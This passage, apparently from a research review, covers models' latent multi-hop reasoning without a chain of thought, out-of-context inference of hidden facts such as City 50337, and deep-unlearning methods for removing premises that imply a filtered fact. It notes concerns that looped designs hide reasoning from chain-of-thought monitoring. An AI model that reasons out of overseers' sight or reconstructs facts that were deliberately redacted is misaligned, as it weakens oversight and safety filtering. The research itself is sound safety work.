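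Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study is small and uses hand-picked questions, and its scores aren't comparable with Greenblatt's. Still, answering four-hop questions without writing out any steps is well beyond what any model managed in Greenblatt's test less than a year earlier.

### Three human minutes

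A broader way to measure unwritten reasoning is by how long a person would need for the same task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) describes work by Redwood Research and others on 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The researchers tested the models on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and didn't let them reason in words before answering.

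They took the time a typical person needs for each question from existing data or small trials, and for the rest from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time, and *h* is its 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Across the models it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. With a chain of thought, models' horizons on software tasks have doubled about twice as fast, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

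Astra seems to be well above this trend. Subramani mentions early indications of a 30-minute horizon, ten times that of GPT-5.5. At one doubling every 373 days, a tenfold increase should take about 3.4 years, but both models appeared in 2026. The 30-minute estimate is very uncertain because Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves too few hard tasks to show where it fails. Under reasonable assumptions about harder tasks, its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

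A time horizon is weak evidence of how well a model answers two-hop questions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmarks test plain recall. Many others require calculation on material in the prompt, which is a different skill from chaining stored facts. Subramani notes that Astra still fails chains that someone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

A model's ability to do mathematics without writing out steps can diverge widely from its ability to compose facts. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that Opus 4.5 could solve problems this way that take a competitor about 3.5 minutes. But Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on Greenblatt's chains of facts. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes or training data of these models, so outsiders can't tell what caused the decline. Still, developers can't assume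 that each new release will compose more, or fewer, facts than the last.

### Size, depth, data and training on reasoning

The commercial models in these tests differ in almost every way, so finding out why composition improved requires comparing models that differ as little as possible apart from the suspected cause.

The closest evidence on size comes from comparisons within a model family. Yang and colleagues found that the larger model in a family always composed more, but only slightly. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. They counted only questions for which all the models in a comparison knew both facts, so the larger models didn't do better simply because they knew more. With a chain of thought, larger models gained far more. In the earlier tests on Llama 2, size improved the first hop but not the second. If size still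 has such a modest effect, it can't easily explain a rise from 9.7% to 60%.

A larger model can also memorise more about which things appear together in its training text. That would raise its scores on questions that can still be answered by a shortcut, even if it composes no better. Greenblatt and Subramani made shortcuts less likely by choosing unusual combinations, but neither checked for co-occurrence as SOCRATES does, so some of the measured gains could come from such memorisation.

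A model's *perplexity* seems to be a better guide than its size. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that OpenAI's models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that the two are strongly correlated. But a developer can lower perplexity with more parameters, more text or better text, so this correlation links composition to better pretraining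 in general, not to any one of these changes.

Depth has stronger experimental support, though only in small networks, where running the same layers twice let a network use facts as second hops that an ordinary network could not. According to press reports, Astra does something similar. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the concern that this design hides the model's reasoning. Subramani thinks looping could explain the jump over Sol, because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. Each pass also carries forward a whole internal state, which can hold much more than the single token that a written step adds.

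OpenAI disputes this. According to Subramani, the company attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, and the longest sequence of computations in Astra is less than twice that in GPT-4. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the improvement, because a more intelligent model would still need some mechanism for retrieving more facts in sequence. The results from small looped networks partly support that objection. But Pachocki also reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning that the model doesn't write out, so both explanations remain possible. Only OpenAI could settle the question, by comparing two models trained on the same text, one with looping and one without.

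The evidence about data is similar. Controlled experiments have used small networks, while commercial models show only suggestive patterns, such as better composition of facts involving countries than of facts involving years. A developer might improve composition by adding many worked problems or synthetic questions to pretraining, without changing the model's design, and nobody outside the company would know.

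Training on reasoning, which rewards a model for solving problems with a written chain of thought, might also teach it to do some of the same steps silently. In the closest comparison, Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2, which had no such training, and its successor Kimi K2.5, which did. Without filler, accuracy at adding two recalled facts rose from 27% for K2 to 39% for K2.5, and accuracy on systems of equations rose from 18% to 31%. However, K2.5 differs from K2 in more than its training on reasoning, and neither task requires chaining stored facts. The gains from filler evidently don't depend on this training, since K2 and DeepSeek V3 had them too. Large size doesn't guarantee them either, since Qwen 3 480B, another very large open model, gained only four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

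### Famous facts and rare ones

Nearly all the facts in these tests are well known. Atomic numbers, Oscar winners and the ages of famous people appear in thousands of documents, often in lists and quizzes. The premises that remain after filtering may appear in only a few technical papers, and a rising score on famous facts is weak evidence that models can combine premises that rare.

In the earlier invented test, immediate answers recovered 7.2% of the removed conclusions because the model had learned both facts for 60% of the questions and combined 12% of those pairs. If a newer model had also learned both facts for 60% of the questions but combined 60% of those pairs, immediate answers would recover 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. But if the premises were so rare that the newer model had learned both for only 5% of the questions, the same improvement in combining them would bring the total to only 3%.

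Even that is probably too high for rare facts, because models seem to know fewer of them and to combine them less readily. Opus 4 did much better when Greenblatt chose more prominent facts, and Subramani found Astra's limits on chains that contained somewhat rare ones. Neither result shows whether the models failed to recall the facts or failed to use them. In a proper test, the models would first be asked for each technical fact on its own. Old and new models would then be compared on pairs of facts that both know, grouped by how often each fact appears in public text.

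Much dangerous science rests on textbook knowledge, and results on famous facts are a reasonable guide to how well models can combine such knowledge. A developer who leaves these premises in the training data can no longer count on a model being unable to combine them in one pass. In the Harrow case, Ida Venn's obscurity still offers some protection. But if Astra's gains do come from looping, and if looping helps large models as it helps small ones, a model could use Fact 2 as a second hop as soon as it has learned it, even if the fact appears only in a biographical dictionary.

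## Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Evidence accumulates across the visitors' letters about the Harrow archive, which contain no chain for a model to follow and no bridge entity to look up. Some arithmetic shows how quickly it adds up.

Suppose the archive is in either the Corn Exchange or the town library, and both seem equally likely at first. Each of 300 letters mentions a detail that is 1.05 times as likely to appear if the building is the Corn Exchange. One letter barely moves the odds, to 1.05 to 1. If the letters are independent, all 300 together give

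1.05³⁰⁰ ≈ 2.3 million to 1.

If a filter deletes 20 of the letters, the odds are still about 860,000 to 1. It would have to delete 253 to bring them below 10 to 1. The odds would be lower with real letters, which are less independent than this because several visitors may repeat a detail from the same guidebook.

But these are the odds for an ideal reasoner. Training only adjusts a model's parameters to predict each letter slightly better, and it isn't obvious that this would lead the model to any conclusion about the building.

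### A hidden value and its traces

According to Evans, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues first defined out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. When a prompt then addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training text stated the relevant fact outright, whereas in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models only on a fact's consequences.

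Their set-up starts with a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. One function, φ_T, generates training documents from *z*, and another, φ_E, generates test questions:

- training documents: *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ ~ φ_T(*z*)
- test questions: *Q* ~ φ_E(*z*)

The test questions look different from the training documents and also require knowledge from pretraining. The test prompts include none of the documents, so a model can do well only if it learned *z* during training. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. In the archive example, *z* is the building, the letters are the training documents, and the test question is where the archive is.

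### City 50337

Their best-known experiment hides five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind codenames such as "City 50337". A typical training document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Others give compass directions, for instance that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just infer the location from a nearby city. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

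The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 documents, or 5,045 per hidden city. When asked for the distance from a hidden city to faraway cities that were not in the training data, the models were off by 283 km on average. They did worse on cities within 2,000 km, perhaps because such short distances were rare in training.

More importantly, the models could often name the city a codename stood for, answering correctly 56% of the time, not counting refusals. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option an average probability of 57%. That question requires a further step from the city to its country's cooking, much like a second hop.

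A model might output "Paris" because Paris is a popular answer. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often the models gave one codename's correct answer when asked about a different codename. A model that named one of the five cities at random would score about 20% on this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

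The choice of cities helped a great deal. In other runs, when the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attribute these errors to a strong bias towards famous places from pretraining, and chose famous cities to avoid them.

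### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks replace geography with simple mathematics.

| Task | Hidden value | One training document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | How often each of four coins lands heads | One coin flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | What each of 19 codenamed functions does | Usually one input and its output | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs of one function | 6,000 |
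| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | 32,000 |

The coin task shows most clearly that models can draw on many documents at once. Two of the coins were fair and two were biased, one towards heads and one equally towards tails. In half of the runs, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and in the other half 80%. Over *n* flips, the expected numbers of heads for a 70% and an 80% coin differ by 0.1*n*, while chance variation grows only with the square root of *n*. To be right 90% of the time, one therefore needs roughly

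*n* ≈ (1.28 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 121 flips.

The researchers' exact calculation gives 122. Given a choice between the two figures, every model output 80%, but those trained on 80% coins did so with more confidence. From that difference alone, the researchers correctly identified the training coins for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. So the models contained the information but could not output it accurately. For coins that landed heads 80% of the time, they had learned a probability above 90%.

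In the function task, GPT-3.5 could often write a correct definition of a function after seeing only inputs and outputs, including some unusual functions such as *x* + 883. But results varied in ways that are hard to explain. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined *x* + 5 correctly, usually answering with a similar function such as *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add, and more so with combining two inferred functions. Even after practice with combinations of other functions, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another.

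A single document in the parity task usually reveals nothing about any one variable. If A + B + C + D is odd, A can still be either 0 or 1, depending on the other three. Determining the values requires combining many such sums. GPT-3.5 still assigned the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models did worst on the mixture of functions, the only task without codenames. They had to identify both functions even though the text never named them. They beat the baseline but still scored poorly. This matters for filtering because hints in ordinary text don't usually share a label that shows they are about the same hidden thing.

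### Training on the documents and reading them

GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The researchers put up to 200 documents in the prompt and asked the same questions, without letting the model write out its reasoning. On cities, coins and parities, it was essentially no better than the baseline. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on the city task but still worse than fine-tuned models.

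The comparison is not quite fair to prompting, because the researchers chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and didn't try to improve the prompts. Still, if GPT-3.5 can't work out the city from 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling the documents from memory when someone asks. It more likely learned the city during training, as a compact way to predict thousands of distances.

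If so, the limits on latent two-hop composition offer less protection here, because a conclusion reached by induction may be in the model's parameters before anyone asks the question.

GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them (they left out the function task because of its cost). On the city task, its distance errors were also smaller, at about 180 km. On the other three, it predicted the training documents no better than GPT-3.5 but still answered more test questions correctly, so its advantage did not come just from learning the training task more thoroughly. However, OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models or their fine-tuning differ, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of size. When the researchers tested Llama 3 on parities, the 70-billion-parameter version was better at using the variables in some new contexts, but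 the 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating their values.

### A fixed direction

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how training on one subject, such as distances, can teach a model about another, such as food, and found a simple explanation for some tasks. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For the main analysis, they applied LoRA to only one layer, which let them see exactly what the training had added to the model's internal state.

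They recorded this addition at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then compared all 780 pairs of these additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 when two lists of numbers lie along the same line and 0 when they are unrelated. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1, so the trained addition shifted the model's state along a single line, almost regardless of the text.

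The researchers next dispensed with LoRA and trained only a fixed list of numbers **v**, called a steering vector, to add to the output of one layer's MLP:

**m**′ = **m** + **v**

For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename. This worked at least as well as LoRA. It also worked for a task in which a model learns to choose risky or safe options without being told which is which, and can then describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. When they applied the logit lens to the direction that LoRA had learned for the cautious version, the top words included "cautious" and "lowering".

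Their tentative explanation is that the model already has a representation of the hidden concept, connected to everything else it has learned about that concept. Training finds a direction that moves the codename towards this representation. Once City 50337 activates enough of what the model has learned about Paris, the model can also answer questions about its country and food, even though no training document mentioned either.

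The explanation has gaps. Wang, Engels and colleagues didn't test coins, parities or mixtures of functions, and it is hard to see how one direction could hold the values of eight separate variables. The learned direction also doesn't simply turn a codename into the city's name. It was very different from the direction obtained by subtracting the model's state at the codename from its state at the real name, and repeated training runs produced different directions. Training LoRA in all layers, which is closer to how pretraining works, failed almost completely on the city and function questions. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't have this problem, but OpenAI's fine-tuning method is not public.

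If the explanation is broadly right, models should find it much easier to infer something they already represent well than something new to them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* supports this with results from eleven open models and 70 relations. In one test, Paris and Munich both have the label "crab" because they are on the same continent, and the model has to infer that rule. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a simple linear formula could read the continent from the model's internal state. Across the 70 relations, this measure correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well each model later inferred the rule. When a model gave Munich the wrong label, that label often belonged to a continent that the formula also ranked highly.

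### From behaviour back to a name

Hints can also appear in the prompt, while the facts that explain them come from the model's training. Inferring the most likely explanation of an observation is called abduction, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tests whether models can do this with facts they learned in training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, came from Berglund and colleagues. The researchers added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave a model a conversation in which it appeared to have answered like one of the chatbots, and asked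 the model what its name was and how it behaves.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any answers and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more answers in German, so the answers explain only part of the higher rate. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's answers. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

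In a second experiment, the researchers put the behaviour into the training data too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that had first read the descriptions of the chatbots began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that hadn't read them took all seven to reach that level. The first model also became more likely to call itself Axolotl over the first few rounds, but then became less likely to do so. The descriptions evidently made the behaviour easier to learn, though the later decline makes it less clear that the model had worked out whose behaviour it was.

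A model would be using abduction to infer a filtered fact if a visitor described the stairwell and the market below the windows, and the model recognised the Corn Exchange from what it had read about the building elsewhere. Removing every link between the archive and the building from the training data would not prevent this, because the visitor supplies the link. One of three chatbots succeeded, so the evidence that models could do this reliably is weak, at least when they can't write out their reasoning.

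### Does this defeat redaction?

A model may be able to deduce a filtered fact because documents that depend on the fact in small ways stay in the training data. A filter that judges documents one at a time has little chance of catching them. A document giving the distance from City 50337 to Sydney looks harmless on its own, as does each of the others. The experiments show that a model can infer a fact from such hints, since GPT-3.5 named cities that no training document had named.

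However, the training data was far more helpful than ordinary text would be. Each hidden city had 5,045 documents. Of these, 5,000 covered 500 known cities, with two types of question and five phrasings of each, and 45 compared the hidden cities with one another or with themselves. Ignoring rephrasings, there were about 1,000 separate hints per city, roughly half of them distances. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. Even with the added errors, about 30 well-spread distances would locate a city to within about 40 km. The coin models were likewise trained on 1,500 flips per coin, each shown four times, when 122 flips would have been enough for an ideal reasoner. The researchers did not test how few hints would be enough.

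Every document about Paris used the same codename, and every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities and that the model had access to their names. No irrelevant text separated the hints. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. They noted that the variety of pretraining data could make inference harder or easier.

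That judgement is now more than two years old, and newer models may need fewer hints. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* comes closer to testing sparse evidence, because some of its labels had as few as four examples. But each example appeared in four wordings and training went through the data 20 times, so the models were trained on each example 80 times. Again, no unrelated text diluted the evidence. The paper's largest model had 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

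### Hints in ordinary text

Research on natural text gives some idea of what can be learned from scattered hints, though it doesn't test whether models state the conclusions. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers based only on the words that tend to appear near it. A simple formula predicted latitude and longitude from these numbers for thousands of places not used to fit it, accounting for 50% to 59% of the variation. People who write about neighbouring places mention similar languages, foods and weather, which is enough to estimate roughly where the places are.

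The information is coarse, though. Most of the success came from putting places in the right part of the world. Within a country, neither the embeddings nor the language models that Barenholtz tested could order places well. Someone reading visitors' letters might likewise work out that the archive is in a market town in a particular region long before working out which building it is. Extracting the information also required a formula fitted to the known coordinates of other places, so the result doesn't show that a model could give the location when asked.

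In many models, the internal representations of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence containing two months, such as one with the phrase "from March to April", from the training text. The circle remained in word embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year. For example, January and February both appear near words about winter, so their representations end up close together even if the two months never share a sentence.

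This is the closest of these results to redaction, because it removes the direct evidence from natural text and leaves the indirect evidence in place. It is also an extremely favourable case, since months are among the most common words in the language and much of the vocabulary varies with the season, whereas a single reading room in Telby affects almost nothing that people write.

A filtered model may also produce a removed fact because the filter missed a copy or rewording of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, deleted passages from the training data that the models could complete word for word, and trained new models from scratch on the rest. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. When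 they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the passages that the new models could still complete had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, or followed a predictable pattern such as counting. A developer whose filtered model names the Corn Exchange should therefore look for a missed or reworded statement before concluding that the model inferred the name from letters.

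### What would make a redacted fact easy to infer

The experiments suggest that an inductive leak is most likely when the hidden thing is famous, many documents depend on it, and something in the text connects those documents. The Harrow archive meets only the last condition, because every letter names it. The Corn Exchange is obscure, and a model that mistakes Ankara for Istanbul could easily guess a better-known building. A common laboratory reagent is more worrying because the model probably represents it well already, and many papers describe its properties or what it does in a procedure.

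The way a developer redacts a name may matter too. If a filter replaces every mention of the reagent with the same placeholder, such as "Compound 17", the placeholder links all the hints, much as City 50337 did. Deleting the passages, or at least using the same placeholder for every redacted substance, would leave the remaining hints without a distinct name to connect them. That would be more like the mixture of functions, where the model did poorly.

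None of the experiments here measures how many natural hints a model needs during pretraining. Researchers could test this by taking an open model's training data, deleting every statement of where certain famous and obscure institutions are located, and adding 10, 100 or 1,000 indirect descriptions of each institution's building in the style of ordinary letters and reviews. A control model would train on the same text with the descriptions shuffled among the institutions. If the first model named the right buildings more often than the control after only ten or so descriptions, redaction would be unreliable. If it took a thousand, most facts that a developer might want to redact would probably be safe from this kind of inference, because few of them are hinted at that often.

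## Deciding which facts to remove when a conclusion can be deduced

If a model can deduce a removed conclusion from premises still in its training data, the developer has to remove some of those premises too. In the Harrow case, removing Fact 1 or Fact 2 is enough only if no other facts lead to the Corn Exchange. The developer therefore has to find every set of facts that implies the conclusion and decide which facts to give up. This is implication-aware removal, which targets facts because the conclusion follows from them, even if they don't state it.

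Most research on this choice concerns unlearning, in which developers change a trained model to remove certain facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can still name the parents of each. Anyone who asks the model about their parents can deduce that they are siblings.

### Deep unlearning

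A 2024 study introduced a stricter goal, *deep unlearning*, which requires that the remaining facts no longer imply the target. Let *K* be the facts that the model knows and *R* the rules for inferring new facts from old ones, such as "people with the same parents are siblings". The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains *K* and everything that follows from it when one applies the rules as often as possible. To deeply unlearn a fact *k*, one must remove a set of facts *U* such that

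*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

where *K* \ *U* is what remains. Superficial unlearning only requires *k* itself to go. A deep unlearning set is *minimal* if putting back any one of its facts would make *k* deducible again. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one, because a quite different set might do the same job with fewer facts.

For a filter, *K* is the set of facts that the training data states, and the rest of the definition is the same. But filtering and unlearning have different practical effects. Unlearning adjusts parameters, so it may only suppress a fact, and it often damages related facts. Filtering has no such side effects on parameters, but it can't delete a fact in isolation. It has to find every text that states the fact, and deleting those texts also removes whatever else they contain.

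Using the closure also means assuming that the model never misses a step in its reasoning. A model that answers immediately is far less reliable than that, so a developer who breaks every derivation may remove more facts than necessary if the model can only be used this way. The assumption is much more realistic for a model that reasons aloud.

### Three routes to the Corn Exchange

Suppose the training data contains Facts 1 and 2 (the archive is in Ida Venn's only building, and Venn designed the Corn Exchange) and four more:

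- Fact 3: The Harrow archive shares a building with the Telby Chess Club.
- Fact 4: The chess club meets in the Telby Corn Exchange.
- Fact 5: The chess club meets in Telby's oldest market hall.
- Fact 6: The Corn Exchange is Telby's oldest market hall.

There are now three derivations of the archive's location:

- through the architect: Facts 1 and 2
- through the club: Facts 3 and 4
- through the club and the market hall: Facts 3, 5 and 6

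No fact appears in all three derivations, so the developer has to remove at least two. Removing Fact 3 breaks both derivations that involve the club, and removing either Fact 1 or Fact 2 breaks the other. The smallest sets are therefore Facts 1 and 3, or Facts 2 and 3. Four larger sets are also minimal, meaning that restoring any one of their facts would make the conclusion deducible again. Each consists of Fact 4, one of Facts 1 and 2, and one of Facts 5 and 6.

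The choice among these sets affects which other questions the model can no longer answer. The table compares both of the smallest sets and one larger set on nine harmless questions.

| Harmless question | Without 1 and 3 | Without 2 and 3 | Without 1, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose building houses the archive? | lost | kept | lost |
| Which club shares the archive's building? | lost | lost | kept |
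| Which building did Ida Venn design? | kept | lost | kept |
| Who designed the Corn Exchange? | kept | lost | kept |
| Who designed Telby's oldest market hall? | kept | lost | kept |
| Who designed the chess club's meeting place? | kept | lost | lost |
| Where does the chess club meet? | kept | kept | lost |
| Does the chess club meet in the oldest market hall? | kept | kept | lost |
| Which building is Telby's oldest market hall? | kept | kept | kept |
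| **Questions lost** | **2** | **5** | **4** |

Removing Facts 1 and 3 does the least collateral damage because both are about the archive, and few other questions depend on them. Removing three facts can do less damage than removing two if only the pair includes Fact 2, which alone helps to answer four of the questions. The damage depends on how people use the facts as well as on how many are removed.

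One overlooked sentence can make a removal fail. Suppose a club history adds Fact 7, that the chess club meets in the only building Ida Venn designed. The number of derivations rises from three to six. Removing Facts 2 and 3 no longer works, because Facts 4 and 7 together imply Fact 2, which restores the first derivation. Removing Facts 1, 4 and 5 also fails, leaving Facts 1 and 3 as the only removal in the table that still works.

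### Why the search becomes hard

Even 20 facts can give a developer many combinations to check. If a deduction has ten steps and either of two facts can supply each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 derivations, but removing both facts for any one step blocks them all. If the same 20 facts instead form ten separate derivations of two facts each, the developer has to remove one fact from every pair, and there are 1,024 possible sets of ten facts to remove.

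In general, the developer needs to remove the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every derivation. Computer scientists call this the minimum hitting set problem, and no known method solves all large cases quickly. The problem is much easier when every derivation is a chain of links from the subject to the answer, as in the Harrow case. The developer then needs a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of links whose removal separates the subject from the answer, and fast methods for finding one have existed for decades. However, many real inferences aren't simple chains. For example, someone might deduce the answer by ruling out every other building in Telby, which requires combining many facts.

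The 2024 study used a procedure that finds minimal sets of facts to remove, but not necessarily the smallest. It works backwards from the target. Whenever a rule would produce an unwanted fact, the procedure marks one of the rule's premises as unwanted too, until it has blocked every way to deduce the target. It then puts back any fact that can return without making the target deducible. For more than half of the facts in a dataset about invented families, the procedure found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

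### How much unlearning destroys

The same study fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the invented families, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 facts, one at a time. The study measured how much of a minimal set each model had lost and how many of the other facts it had kept. No method reached 80% on both measures. The best result came from Llama 2 7B with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target text less likely. The model had kept 77% of the other facts by the time it had lost at least 80% of a minimal set.

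Unlearning only the target fact did little damage. Most of the damage came from also unlearning other facts so that the target couldn't be deduced, and a single target sometimes required removing more than ten facts. The losses were concentrated among facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Some of this loss was a side effect of changing the models' parameters. Filtering wouldn't have that side effect, so the figures probably overstate the damage from removing the same facts from the training data.

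Wang and colleagues' method, DUMIC, tries to reduce the damage by choosing the facts more carefully. It has three stages:

1. Search. DUMIC asks the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing the model mentions, and so on to a limited depth. It also reads the intermediate layers for entities that the model represents but doesn't mention.
2. Select. Another model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target, and DUMIC discards paths that fail.
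3. Sever. DUMIC finds a minimum cut through the remaining paths. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it, so the cut tends to spare facts that the model knows well.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two open models with five unlearning methods, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each model. They compared it with unlearning only the targets and with unlearning every supporting fact the search found. Their forgetting score reaches its maximum of 1 when every known path to a target contains a fact the model now gets wrong. They also checked how often the model's answers about other nearby facts stayed the same. The table gives the results for one unlearning method, which penalises the unwanted answers while continuing to train the model on facts it should keep.

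| Model | What the method unlearns | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

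On Qwen, the cut achieves most of the forgetting with a small part of the damage caused by removing all supporting facts, though not in every case. With plain gradient ascent, Qwen kept 75% of its answers about nearby facts after the cut, hardly more than the 71% it kept after losing all supporting facts. Some perfect forgetting scores also mean little. When gradient ascent removed all supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was 1.00, but all of the model's answers about nearby facts changed and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero. Its score on a general-knowledge test barely fell.

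In the targets-only rows, unlearning the targets also weakened many supporting facts, because changes to the parameters affect other facts too. Filtering only the statements of a conclusion out of the training data would not weaken its premises.

The search is the weakest part of the method. It found 1,376 valid paths for Gemma, about half of the 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books, and it found no path for 7 of the 100 targets. Without the entities from intermediate layers, it would have found none for 24. A missed path can leave the target deducible, though a cut sometimes happens to break such a path because paths share facts. The average forgetting score on Qwen also fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a developer worried about dangerous science might have many more. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poorer coverage of the additional targets.

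### Asking for a forgotten fact indirectly

A related benchmark tests the opposite direction, in which the forgotten fact is a step in answering a longer question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. After a model has unlearned his citizenship, they ask it on which continent he was a citizen. If it answers "Europe", it may still be using the fact it appeared to have forgotten.

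They built six kinds of indirect question, applied six unlearning methods to three models, and measured

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. One method measures how extra training on the unwanted facts changes the parameters, then subtracts that change from the original parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, its forget quality was 59% on direct questions, 64% on chains like the one about Louis Joseph, 35% on questions that could be answered by elimination, and 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another method made the same model more accurate on that last kind of question than before unlearning.

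Chained questions did not consistently leak more than direct ones. Forgetting was greater on chained questions in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method. Elimination questions may leak more partly because they narrow down the candidates, which makes guessing easier.

Qian and colleagues don't test whether the remaining facts imply the forgotten one, so a developer can't use their scores to decide which premises to remove. But the scores do suggest how to test the result. A model that fails when asked where the archive is might still answer correctly when told that it is in neither the library nor the town hall.

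### Premises that only make a conclusion likely

Strict rules of inference suit family trees, but in much of science, facts usually make a conclusion more or less likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive whose position nobody states. Reports that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs decisions each provide some evidence that they are the chief executive.

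The researchers replace the yes-or-no definition with a threshold. They record how confident the model is in each supporting fact and give the facts to a judge, which scores from 0 to 5 how strongly they imply the target. The model has unlearned the target at level γ if the score is no higher than γ. They used another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as the judge and told it to use only the facts supplied.

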